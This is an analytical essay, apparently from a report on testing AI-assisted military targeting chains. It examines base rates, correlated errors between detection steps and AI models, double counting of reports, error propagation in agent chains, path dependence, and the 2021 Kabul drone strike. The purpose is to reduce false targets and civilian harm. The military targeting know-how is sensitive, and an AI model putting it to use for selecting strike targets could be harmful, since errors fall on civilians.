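Chaining has some measured support. Athey, Sawmya and Shavit (2025), in *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy*, ran a coarse detector over microscope images and a fine one only where the coarse one had found something. This took 30 to 75 per cent less time than running the fine detector everywhere, with similar accuracy. In one set of mouse brain images, the chain missed one more cell and marked one more false cell than the fine detector alone. Taking less time is valuable for armed forces that can't examine every object closely, but the coarse step did not make the results more accurate.

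Their formulas also show that an empty spot is more likely to pass both steps if it shares a block with a real cell, because the coarse step judges whole blocks and so passes the spot as easily as the cell. With the rates in their illustration, an isolated empty spot passes both steps 0.5 per cent of the time, and one in the same block as a cell passes 4 per cent of the time. Similarly, a drilling rig parked beside a real launcher would be more likely to be mistaken for a launcher if the find step flagged the whole yard and only the fix step looked at individual trucks.

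### What added steps cost

Each additional strict step loses almost as many valid targets as the one before but removes far fewer false positives. If errors are independent, step two in the 10,000-object example loses 9 valid targets and removes 470 false positives. Step three loses 8 and removes about 24. A fourth step would lose 7 and remove 1. Whether the fourth step is worthwhile depends on how a commander weighs seven launchers that may fire tonight against one drilling crew.

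Jacques found a similar turning point in simulations of two munitions searching for one target. Normally, each munition attacks whatever it recognises as a target. Jacques compared this with a rule that the second munition must confirm the first one's report before both attack. With many false targets and a weak warhead, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the real target from 14.3 to 37.5 per cent. With few false targets and a strong warhead, it lowered the chance from 72.3 to 70.3 per cent. Attacks on false targets affect these figures only by wasting munitions, and the people they might kill are not counted. A legal reviewer could reasonably accept a two-point loss of effectiveness for a check that prevents attacks on false targets.

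The calculation also assumes that every step can stop a nomination. If any one of the three steps can nominate a target by itself, as when several sensors feed the same target list, 1,412 false positives get through instead of 1. If two of the three are enough, the chain keeps 97 valid targets and 72 false ones. In its HIV guidance, WHO (2023) advises against using a third test to break a tie between two others, because studies found that this produces more false positives. The extra test can overturn a negative result. A tester should therefore find out what happens when steps disagree before counting them as filters.

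### How the base rate changes the result

The example has one valid target per hundred objects. The next table varies only that rate and shows what share of the final nominations is valid.

| Valid targets among 10,000 objects | One step, or three with shared errors | Two independent steps | Three independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 24% | 85% |
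| 1 | 0.2% | 3% | 37% |

The software is the same in every row. One step may be tolerable if valid targets are common, but even three independent steps produce mostly wrong nominations if valid targets are very rare. WHO's HIV guidance follows the same logic. When fewer than 5 per cent of people test positive, two positive tests become considerably less reliable as proof of infection, while three remain reliable. In the data of Kosack and colleagues, only 75.8 per cent of the people whom the worst combination of tests would diagnose under the two-test strategy actually had HIV. For the worst combination under the three-test strategy, the figure was 98.7 per cent.

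A fabric inspection system gives a smaller example from industry. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), 20 of 249 images showed defects. The first step passed all 20 to the second, along with 113 images of sound cloth, so 85 per cent of the images that reached the second step were false alarms. A manager who looked only at the share of defects caught would have wrongly judged the first step flawless.

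NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a leaked presentation from the US signals intelligence agency, describes software that searched phone records from Pakistan for people who behaved like known couriers. It scanned about 55 million phone identifiers. In one test it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary users and missed half of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that 0.18 per cent of 55 million would be about 99,000 people. The presentation also gave a rate of 0.008 per cent in certain circumstances, which would be about 4,400 people.

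If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers (a guess to illustrate the arithmetic), the software would have flagged 500 of them along with 99,000 other people. A second check with the same error rates and independent errors would have cut this to 250 couriers and 178 others. Being flagged is not the same as being struck, and these numbers alone are not evidence that anyone died because of this list. But later steps would have to rule out the 99,000 people the first step wrongly flagged.

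Base rates also change during a war. As an army destroys the launchers it can find, fewer remain among the same number of trucks, so the share of wrong nominations rises even if the software hasn't changed. In the table, when the number of valid targets falls from 100 to 10, the share of valid nominations from a chain with shared errors falls from 15 per cent to under 2. Good results in the first week are therefore weak evidence that the chain will work well in the sixth. An army that lowers its cut-off when targets run short, as Israeli officers described with Lavender, adds more false positives when the base rate is probably falling.

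The error rate at each step may also change, at least where people are involved. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, studied how often observers reported targets that were not there. The observers' state of mind, including how many targets they had learned to expect, affected false alarms much more than the amount of clutter in the scene did. A false alarm rate measured on a test range full of targets may therefore not hold in a village that contains only one.

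Testers can partly correct for this. Cazares suggests filling half of a test set with valid targets, to save money, and then recalculating the share of true alarms with a realistic base rate. Without that recalculation the result is badly misleading. For one step in the 10,000-object example, 95 per cent of alarms would be true in such a test, but only 15 per cent in the field. Nobody knows the true base rate in a war zone, so testers would have to repeat the calculation with several.

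### How uncertainty grows along the chain

The calculations so far have treated the rate for each step as exact, but real rates are estimated from tests, which are often small. Kerekes (2008) noted that many studies of target-detection software analyse only one or two images. The courier software's miss rate came from seven known couriers, so missing one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by 14 percentage points.

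In the bowel cancer data, the first test caught 9 of 10 cancers, but Fanshawe and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55.5 to 99.7 per cent for that rate. If three steps in a targeting chain all had a true rate at the bottom of that interval, only 17 of 100 valid targets would get through all three, compared with 99 if the rates were at the top.

False positives are worse in this respect, because their rates are small and multiplying them magnifies any proportional error. If a module wrongly passes 5 of 100 non-targets in a test, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 1.6 and 11.3 per cent, a sevenfold range. Across three independent steps with the same true rate, the range becomes more than three-hundredfold, and the number of false positives left from 9,900 non-targets could be anywhere from almost none to about 14. Even 14 is far below 401, so uncertainty about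 how much the errors overlap can matter more than uncertainty about the rates.

As a rough rule, the proportional uncertainty of a chain of similar steps grows with the square root of the number of steps if the errors in the estimates are unrelated, and with the number of steps if the errors are all in the same direction. The beta-Bernoulli example shows both cases. Each step averages 0.909 with a standard deviation of 0.08, or 9 per cent of its value. If the rates of six steps vary separately, the chain averages 0.564 with a standard deviation of 0.13, or 23 per cent. If all six rates rose and fell together, perhaps because bad weather affects every sensor, the chain would average 0.625 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

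Adams and colleagues report a variance of 0.246 for this example. This measures the spread of a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails, rather than the uncertainty of the estimate. It would be just as large if the chain's true success rate were known to be exactly 56.4 per cent. More testing reduces the estimate's standard deviation of 0.13 but leaves the variance of a single attempt almost unchanged.

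Multiplying estimates can also give a result that is wrong by a wide margin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how often an AI system could complete a cyberattack with several phases. Multiplying the estimates for each phase gave 8.4 per cent, while evidence about the whole attack gave 60 per cent. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question and uses the higher figure in its totals. The gap could be partly explained if phases tend to succeed or fail together, or if an attacker can try again.

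For a targeting chain, a tester should therefore give a range instead of a single figure, calculated for several base rates and for both independent and shared errors. The result for independent errors alone would be the supplier's best case. The most useful number to add is the share of the first step's false positives that the second step also passes. If this share is close to the second step's ordinary false positive rate, multiplying the two steps' rates is roughly right. If it is close to the rate at which the second step passes valid targets, the second step barely distinguishes those false positives from valid targets.

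## Checking whether the steps make the same mistakes

A second step may repeat most of the first step's false positives because the objects themselves are hard to tell apart. Some drilling rigs, for example, look like launchers in any camera's images. The two steps may also share something that causes the same errors in both, such as a database or a model, which engineers call a common cause. These two problems need different remedies, and the modules' names rarely show which one applies.

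### Looking for a common cause

The search starts from the map of hand-overs. For each step, the tester writes down:

- the databases and maps it reads
- the sensors that supply it
- the base model and the training data
- the contractor who built or configured it
- the written definition of a target

Any entry that appears at two steps could make both fail. For example, the image models in the find and fix steps may come from different suppliers, but both suppliers may have started from the same public model and the same photographs of launchers, none of which shows a drilling rig.

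The search also has to go back more than one step. An analyst may confirm the label "launcher" against a database entry that a colleague wrote based on an earlier "launcher" label. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists eleven layers where an AI system can fail, from hardware and power supply up to the coordination of several AI agents. The lower layers are easy to forget, but a wrong clock on a shared server could shift the times of both the drone video and the intercepted calls, so that a call appears to come from the truck.

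Combining steps in one platform tends to add common causes of error. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that fuses intercepts, satellite images and social media posts, ranks the targets, and then generates strike options with estimates of civilian harm. An outdated record of one building could distort both the ranking and the harm estimate.

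Using different suppliers is weak evidence that the steps will make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on using several language models to check one another, offers a sensible default. It treats the models' failures as correlated if they share a model family, a prompt template or a document collection, unless test data justify a lower estimate of the correlation.

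A shared definition is probably the hardest common cause to spot, because every module can follow it correctly. The best evidence comes from the Launch Interceptor Program, a small piece of defence software that uses radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1986, 27 programmers at two universities wrote it separately from the same specification, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests, and ran those on a million random inputs.

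There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The errors clustered in two of the specification's fifteen conditions. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Switching tools often didn't help, since 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

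Ron and colleagues still recommend using several programs, because a majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68 per cent never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none on more than 419, so voting removed the faults found in only one program but not those that several shared.

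### Counting one report twice

In circular reporting, one report arrives by two routes and looks like two reports. Suppose a signals unit intercepts a call about "the long vehicle" and enters it in a database. Another agency includes the call in its daily summary without naming the origin, and the fusion software counts the call twice.

Suppose that 10 per cent of such trucks are launchers, and that the report is nine times as likely to appear if the truck is a launcher as if it isn't. The odds that the truck is a launcher start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 makes them 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If the software counts the same report again, it multiplies by 9 a second time and gets 81 to 9, or 90 per cent. A third copy would bring the figure to almost 99 per cent. The correct answer is still 50 per cent, because the copies contain nothing new. A commander who requires 85 per cent would hold fire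 after the first report, but would wrongly approve the strike once the software counted the summary as new evidence.

An independent second report of the same strength would justify the 90 per cent, so a reader cannot detect the mistake from the figure alone. Many real cases fall between an independent report and a repeated one. If two translators work separately on the same call, the second translation adds some evidence because it could have exposed an error in the first. If their agreement is twice as likely for a launcher as for a rig, the probability of a launcher rises to 67 per cent.

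Position estimates have the same problem. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that if software fuses an estimate with itself as though the two were independent, the calculated variance halves, although the estimate has not improved. The book also considers two computers that repeatedly exchange estimates. Suppose each starts with its own measurement of a parked truck, with a standard error of 10 metres. Combining the two measurements correctly gives a standard error of about 7 metres. After four messages, one of the computers would report 3.5 metres, with no new measurements of the truck.

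Robotics researchers call this rumour propagation. Software can prevent it by recording which data each estimate already contains, but *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) notes that this becomes cumbersome in large networks. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that two data streams can also overlap because they use the same map. It recommends comparing actual errors with the uncertainty the software reports. A tester could park a truck at a surveyed spot and see whether the fused position keeps missing it by more than the stated error allows. If it does, somebody has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise.

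### Covariance intersection and its cost

Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. Ordinary fusion adds up the precision of the two estimates, where precision is one divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the formula:

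P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

A and B describe the uncertainty of the two estimates in every direction, and P describes the uncertainty of the combined estimate. The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes P as small as possible. Because the weights add up to one, evidence shared by both estimates can't count twice.

If two sensors each locate the truck to within 10 metres in every direction, ordinary fusion gives a combined error of 7.1 metres and covariance intersection gives 10. With covariance intersection, the second sensor therefore doesn't improve the stated precision, even if the sensors are independent. The method does better when the sensors are precise in different directions. If one has an error of 10 metres east to west and 40 metres north to south, and the other has the reverse, covariance intersection gives 13.7 metres in both directions and ordinary fusion gives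 9.7. The area of uncertainty under covariance intersection is about half that of either sensor alone, but twice what independent sensors would justify.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the loss of precision as modest, but *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the method's bound is very conservative. How much precision the method wastes depends on how independent the data are, which the user doesn't know. Cros, Amblard and colleagues recover some of this precision in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024) by treating the known part of the overlap separately, but this requires a record of what the estimates share.

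A wider error estimate might lead staff to hold the strike, or to choose a larger weapon to be sure of hitting the truck, so it does not necessarily make people nearby safer. Covariance intersection also cannot correct a bias that both sensors share. If both rely on a map that is 30 metres off, both will place the truck in the wrong yard.

If the same weighting is applied to the truck's identity, each of the two reports counts half. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 9 (√9 × √9), so the probability stays at 50 per cent. This is correct if the second report copies the first, but too low if the two are independent.

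### Whether different AI models fail together

Using a second AI model as a check costs little and takes seconds. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it helps, but much less than an independent check would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. An army that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

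Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

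Image models are closer to the find and fix steps. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 public image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. The researchers trained a small output layer on each encoder for five medical tasks, such as outlining polyps, and counted how often the models did badly on the same images. Depending on the task, four different encoders were equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones on average.

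Those figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 between failures. If the same correlation held for two targeting modules that each wrongly pass 5 per cent of non-targets, the second would repeat about 17 to 55 per cent of the first's false positives, instead of 5 per cent. In the 10,000-object example, that would leave 83 to 270 false positives after step two instead of 25. Choi and colleagues counted the worst third of results as failures, so the correlation for rarer errors could be quite different.

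The type of image task also matters. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted errors into groups of similar images and found that four object detectors, which mark where things are, shared 86 per cent of their worst groups, while three classifiers, which name what is in a picture, shared 31 per cent. Checking one detector with another may therefore help less than checking one classifier with another, although the classifiers in this test only had to tell species of bear apart.

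Running the same model twice is a poor way to catch its errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on objects in images, and a second run repeated 64 to 83 per cent of the first run's errors. A different model was better at flagging them. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow a winding path through an image and list the colours along it, a task somewhat like tracking a truck through traffic. When two runs of one model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases.

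Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Hard images could explain some of the agreement, but Choi and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found that models built on the same encoder still failed together more often than others did. Jo's point does matter when choosing a remedy. Retraining may help if both models learned from the same poor photographs, but if a rig and a launcher look the same from above, the chain needs a different sensor.

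### Errors in chains of AI agents

AI agents are language models that plan and use tools, and developers often split a task among several of them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked without central coordination and 4.4-fold with it. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced while working, and not the increase in wrong answers.

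The paper puts the number of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Its overall averages imply ratios of 1.18 for uncoordinated agents, which failed 63 per cent of tasks, and 1.01 for centrally coordinated ones. The uncoordinated agents also worked side by side rather than in a chain, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The 17.2 figure is therefore not an estimate of how errors build up when a find step feeds a fix step.

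The experiment covered 260 combinations of task set, model and team design. The next table shows how the best and worst team designs changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
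| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before one of them combined the findings. They did badly in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before. Teams also had the same total amount of computing as single agents, so messages between agents left less for the task. By analogy, dividing the search for evidence about a truck among agents might help, but dividing a sequence of dependent decisions might not.

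Other experiments examine chains directly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), one agent passed a wrong answer to another that had enough evidence to correct it. The second agent sometimes cited the correct evidence but adopted the wrong answer anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs and found that errors typically passed through five recorded hand-overs before anything looked wrong. Misread observations tended to pass through more steps than invented facts, with medians of 8.5 and 5, although the higher figure is based on only ten cases. In targeting, mistaking a drilling rig for a launcher would be a misread observation.

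A check at the end may come too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed errors through a chain of agents that wrote financial analyses. It found that 60.7 per cent of the errors survived without any check, compared with 58.4 per cent when there was a check at the end. Earlier agents had turned checkable figures into confident prose, so the last agent had little left to verify. The chance that an error would escape later checks rose from 25 per cent at the first hand-over to 89 per cent at the last. This suggests checking a translated call before another program turns it into a risk score.

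A model's own earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn, even though the scoring ignored errors carried over from previous totals. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free record, because the text had grown longer.

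Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before they answer were largely immune. An army that turns off the reasoning step to save time might bring the problem back. Step-by-step reasoning also did not stop the agents from adopting a wrong answer from another agent. The effect would apply mainly to language models that read their own earlier assessments, since an image model that judges each frame separately has no record of its earlier judgments.

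### What carries over to targeting

The percentages from office and coding tasks do not apply to targeting. They depend on the models and questions, and most of the tests count any wrong answer as an error, whereas the greatest danger in targeting is a false positive among many harmless objects. The measure used for multiple-choice questions wouldn't work, because if the only labels are "launcher" and "not a launcher", two models that are wrong about the same rig always give the same wrong answer.

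Some of the mechanisms probably carry over. The arithmetic of double counting is the same for any evidence, and a later step cannot recover details it never receives. The interceptor programs show that a shared specification can mislead separate developers in defence software too. The medical image results are a closer match than the text results, but they do not involve deliberate deception such as camouflage. An enemy may build decoys, and a good decoy could cause every image model in the chain to make the same mistake, so shared errors may be more common in war than in these tests.

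A tester therefore has to measure how much the mistakes of the chain's own modules overlap, using images that include many drilling rigs, cranes and fire engines. Testing ordinary and difficult images separately, much as Nogueira and colleagues separated standard tests from edge cases, helps show how much of the overlap is due to the difficulty of the images.

### Separate sources, separate models and source tracking

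A separate source is the strongest of the three safeguards against a misleading image because it can supply evidence that the image doesn't contain. Someone who has watched the crew drill for water can settle the question for every model. But such evidence takes time to get and may not exist. Staff also need a rule for what counts as separate. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, treats two claims as independent only if they trace back to entirely different original sources. This rule excludes copied reports, but it also excludes a second translator's careful recheck of the same call.

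Separate models are cheaper and faster, and they can catch errors that only one of them makes. They cannot supply information missing from the image, and they may share training data or a definition. Flagging disagreements between models is more useful than taking a majority vote, because the majority can overrule the one model that is right. However, if any disagreement stops a nomination, the chain will also miss more real launchers.

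Source tracking records where each claim came from and which steps changed it. It is the direct remedy for circular reporting, and it shows whether supposedly separate sources and models are separate. But it adds no evidence about the truck, and a well-documented report can still be wrong. The record is also easy to break. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks whether each agent passes on the claim's source, evidence, level of support and history. It scores each stage only against what that stage received, so the fourth stage can score well even if the first lost some of this information. Tracing evidence through summaries and reasoning is still an open problem, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

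Even a complete record helps only if the next step uses it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that language models can recognise that reports share an origin and still fail to discount them. It is safer to have ordinary software group the reports by source before a language model receives them. Intelligence agencies often hide who supplied a report, which makes this grouping harder. They could attach the same anonymous code to every report from one source, which would reveal duplicates without naming the source. However, a code that appears often enough might help someone identify the source.

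Source tracking should probably come first, because without it nobody can tell how many separate pieces of evidence there are. If time allows, the next check on the truck should come from a different sensor or a witness. In the meantime, another model can examine the drone image. If it returns "drilling rig", staff should look again, even if two other models have returned "launcher".

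## Finding early choices that later steps cannot undo

Staff may already have nominated the truck as a target, matched a weapon to it and sent their only spare drone elsewhere by the time a second image model labels it "drilling rig". The new label is as informative as it would have been an hour earlier, but acting on it now means undoing other people's work. Economists have studied this problem, which they call path dependence, since the 1980s. Their examples come from markets, but the mechanism can help a tester find the choices in a targeting chain that will be hardest to reverse.

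### Keyboards and coloured balls

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to around 1870, when an inventor kept rearranging the keys to make the type bars jam less often. Later designs avoided jams in other ways, yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY. David gives three reasons. A typewriter was useful only to someone who knew its layout, a layout became more attractive as more people used it, and typists could not easily relearn, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply.

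*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models buyers choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can lock such a market into one technology, not necessarily the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. The model doesn't establish how often this happens. David called the QWERTY keyboard story merely illustrative. Later, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, he was still answering critics who dismissed the theory as "blackboard economics".

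The Pólya urn, a thought experiment in probability, illustrates the mechanism. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level. The first draw moves the share of its colour from 50 to 67 per cent, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. If the first three balls are all red, which happens in a quarter of runs, the urn ends up mostly red 94 per cent of the time. In an urn that started with 50 balls of each colour, the same three draws would make almost no difference.

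Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the same draws from the urn, in any order, leave the same odds for the next draw, although people often use the urn to show that the order of events matters. For example, two reds followed by a black leave the same five balls as a black followed by two reds. Early draws matter because they change which balls come out later. The urn is therefore a good model of a search that keeps returning to the place where it first found something, but it does not explain why an analyst who reads the same three reports in a different order might reach a different conclusion.

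A tester needs to look for both effects, using a different test for each. Feeding the chain the same evidence in several orders would reveal the analyst's problem but not the urn's, because in the urn the evidence itself changes from run to run. To find the urn's problem, the tester has to let the chain select where to look for evidence, and start it several times from different target lists.

### The same evidence in a different order

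Suppose again that 10 per cent of long trucks are launchers, and that there are three independent pieces of evidence about the truck under netting. An intercepted call about "the long vehicle" is nine times as likely if the truck is a launcher than if it is a rig. A radar return and a farmer's report of drill pipe are each four times as likely if it is a rig, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The table shows the probability that the truck is a launcher after each piece of evidence arrives.

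| Order of arrival | After the first | After the second | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, radar, farmer | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Radar, call, farmer | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Radar, farmer, call | 3% | 0.7% | 6% |

The odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 9, 1/4 and 1/4, in any order, gives 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6 per cent. An analyst or program that waits for all the evidence will therefore reach the same answer regardless of the order.

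Suppose staff nominate any truck that reaches 50 per cent, and then stop looking for other explanations. If the call arrives first, they nominate the truck. In the other two orders, the truck never gets above 20 per cent, so they don't nominate it. If each of the three items is equally likely to arrive first, the truck has a one in three chance of becoming a target because of timing alone.

The 50 per cent estimate was correct when staff calculated it, since half the trucks with only that call against them would be launchers. The mistake was to stop the search then. A tester should therefore ask what the chain stops doing when it crosses a threshold, as well as where the threshold is. If nomination only sends more sensors to the truck, the order matters much less.

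People may also interpret evidence differently depending on its order. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot air defence officers in simulators. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and made different decisions about engaging them when the same information came in a different order. Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* that the early information prevailed if officers could explain away the newest item, and the newest prevailed if they couldn't. An analyst might dismiss an odd radar return as an effect of the netting, but would find it hard to dismiss a video of the mast upright and drilling.

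### Where a targeting chain commits itself

The first place to look is the order that sends a sensor to confirm a label, because how much the flight reveals depends on what staff ask the operator to find. Suppose the drone checks for a long chassis, visible on 95 per cent of launchers and 90 per cent of rigs. A positive result raises the probability of a launcher only from 50 to 51 per cent, but the log will probably record that a second sensor confirmed the label. Suppose instead that the drone looks for drill pipe, visible beside 80 per cent of rigs and 5 per cent of launchers. Finding pipe lowers the probability of a launcher from 50 to 6 per cent, and not finding it raises the probability to 83 per cent.

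Sensors are also scarce. Page argues that path dependence often comes from constraints on time, space or money that rule out alternatives. A drone circling the village yard cannot watch the road, so the database fills with sightings from the yard and has none from the road, whether or not launchers use the road.

A track can also preserve a mistake if a user takes its length as support for the label. Each new video frame improves the estimate of where the truck is, but may add nothing about what it is, even over 200 unbroken frames. Breaks in the track are worse, because the tracker may pick up the wrong vehicle afterwards. If the chance of this is 10 per cent each time the truck passes behind trees, the tracker has only a 59 per cent chance of still following the original truck after five such gaps. Confidence that the tracked vehicle is a launcher should by then have fallen from 80 per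 cent to about 47 per cent, unless the other vehicles might be launchers too, but many trackers would carry the original label forward unchanged.

The same thing can happen on a target list over years. An analyst enters a building as a barracks, a planner cites the entry, and a later reviewer renews it partly because the planner relied on it. If 3 per cent of listed buildings changed their use each year, about 26 per cent of ten-year-old entries would be wrong. The outdated entry for the school in Minab is an example.

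Assigning a weapon and a time slot adds little or no evidence but makes a reversal harder. David's three reasons apply fairly well here. The harm estimate, the weapon match and the flight plan all have to fit the label "launcher", each further unit that works from the label makes a change more disruptive, and the crew cannot recover the fuel and hours it has used. The economic analogy is limited, though, because a commander who cancels a strike on a drilling rig gives up only a plan, whereas a typist who switched keyboards gave up a real skill.

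Later estimates can also stay too close to earlier ones, which psychologists call anchoring. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how the error developed over about eight hours. Three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, the targeting team was looking for a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. After wrongly identifying the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, as a possible ISIS operative, they saw a laptop bag as a match with the earlier attack and mistook water containers for explosives. They then judged another man to be a combatant because he was with Ahmadi. They apparently didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid organisation.

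Small misreadings like these add up quickly. If a laptop bag, a stop and some containers are each equally likely for an aid worker and an attacker, a 50 per cent suspicion that someone is an attacker should stay at 50 per cent. An analyst who treats each as twice as likely for an attacker reaches 89 per cent after the third.

The lead investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Said also warned against generalising from a strike made under such time pressure. His warning is fair when it comes to how often such errors happen, and in the published accounts the fault lies more with how people read the evidence than with any software. But automated steps can speed up the same sequence if each starts from the previous label.

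### From assessment back to finding

The targeting cycle ends with assessment, and the results feed into the next search. The first assessment doesn't check what the target was, so the record of a destroyed drilling rig may appear to confirm the rule that selected it, such as "long truck, netting, edge of village".

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the first step passed 90 valid targets and 495 false positives. Suppose an army struck all 585 and recorded every hit as a destroyed launcher. Its records would make the rule look perfect, though only 15 per cent of the targets were valid. If engineers then retrained the image model on those records, 85 per cent of the new examples labelled "launcher" would be something else. The trucks that the army didn't strike would not help correct the error, because no one would have assessed them.

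In Kabul, the assessment briefly seemed to confirm the mistake. The day after the strike, General Hank Taylor told reporters that it had "successfully hit the target" and set off significant secondary explosions (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). Such explosions would have suggested that the car carried a bomb, but Said later thought that the missile had probably ignited a gas tank. The Pentagon admitted the civilian deaths on 17 September (Rev, *Pentagon Announces Civilian Deaths in Kabul Airstrike*, 2021), after newspapers had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Just Security asks whether burning gas tanks had served as proof of a bomb-maker in earlier strikes that reporters could not reach.

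The best-studied parallel is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn in which each colour stands for a district and each recorded crime adds a ball of that district's colour. If two districts have the same crime rate, the software's long-run estimate is a random draw whose odds depend only on the records it started with. If their rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the software eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate.

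Ensign and colleagues used crime records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California, to simulate a system that divides police patrols between two districts. An accurate system would have sent 57 per cent of patrols to the busier district, but the simulated one ended up sending 100 per cent. They then added crimes that residents had reported, which do not depend on where the police go. With equal weight on both sources, their formula gives about 60 per cent, which is still too high but much closer. They acknowledge that this comparison assumes residents report crime accurately and at the same rate everywhere.

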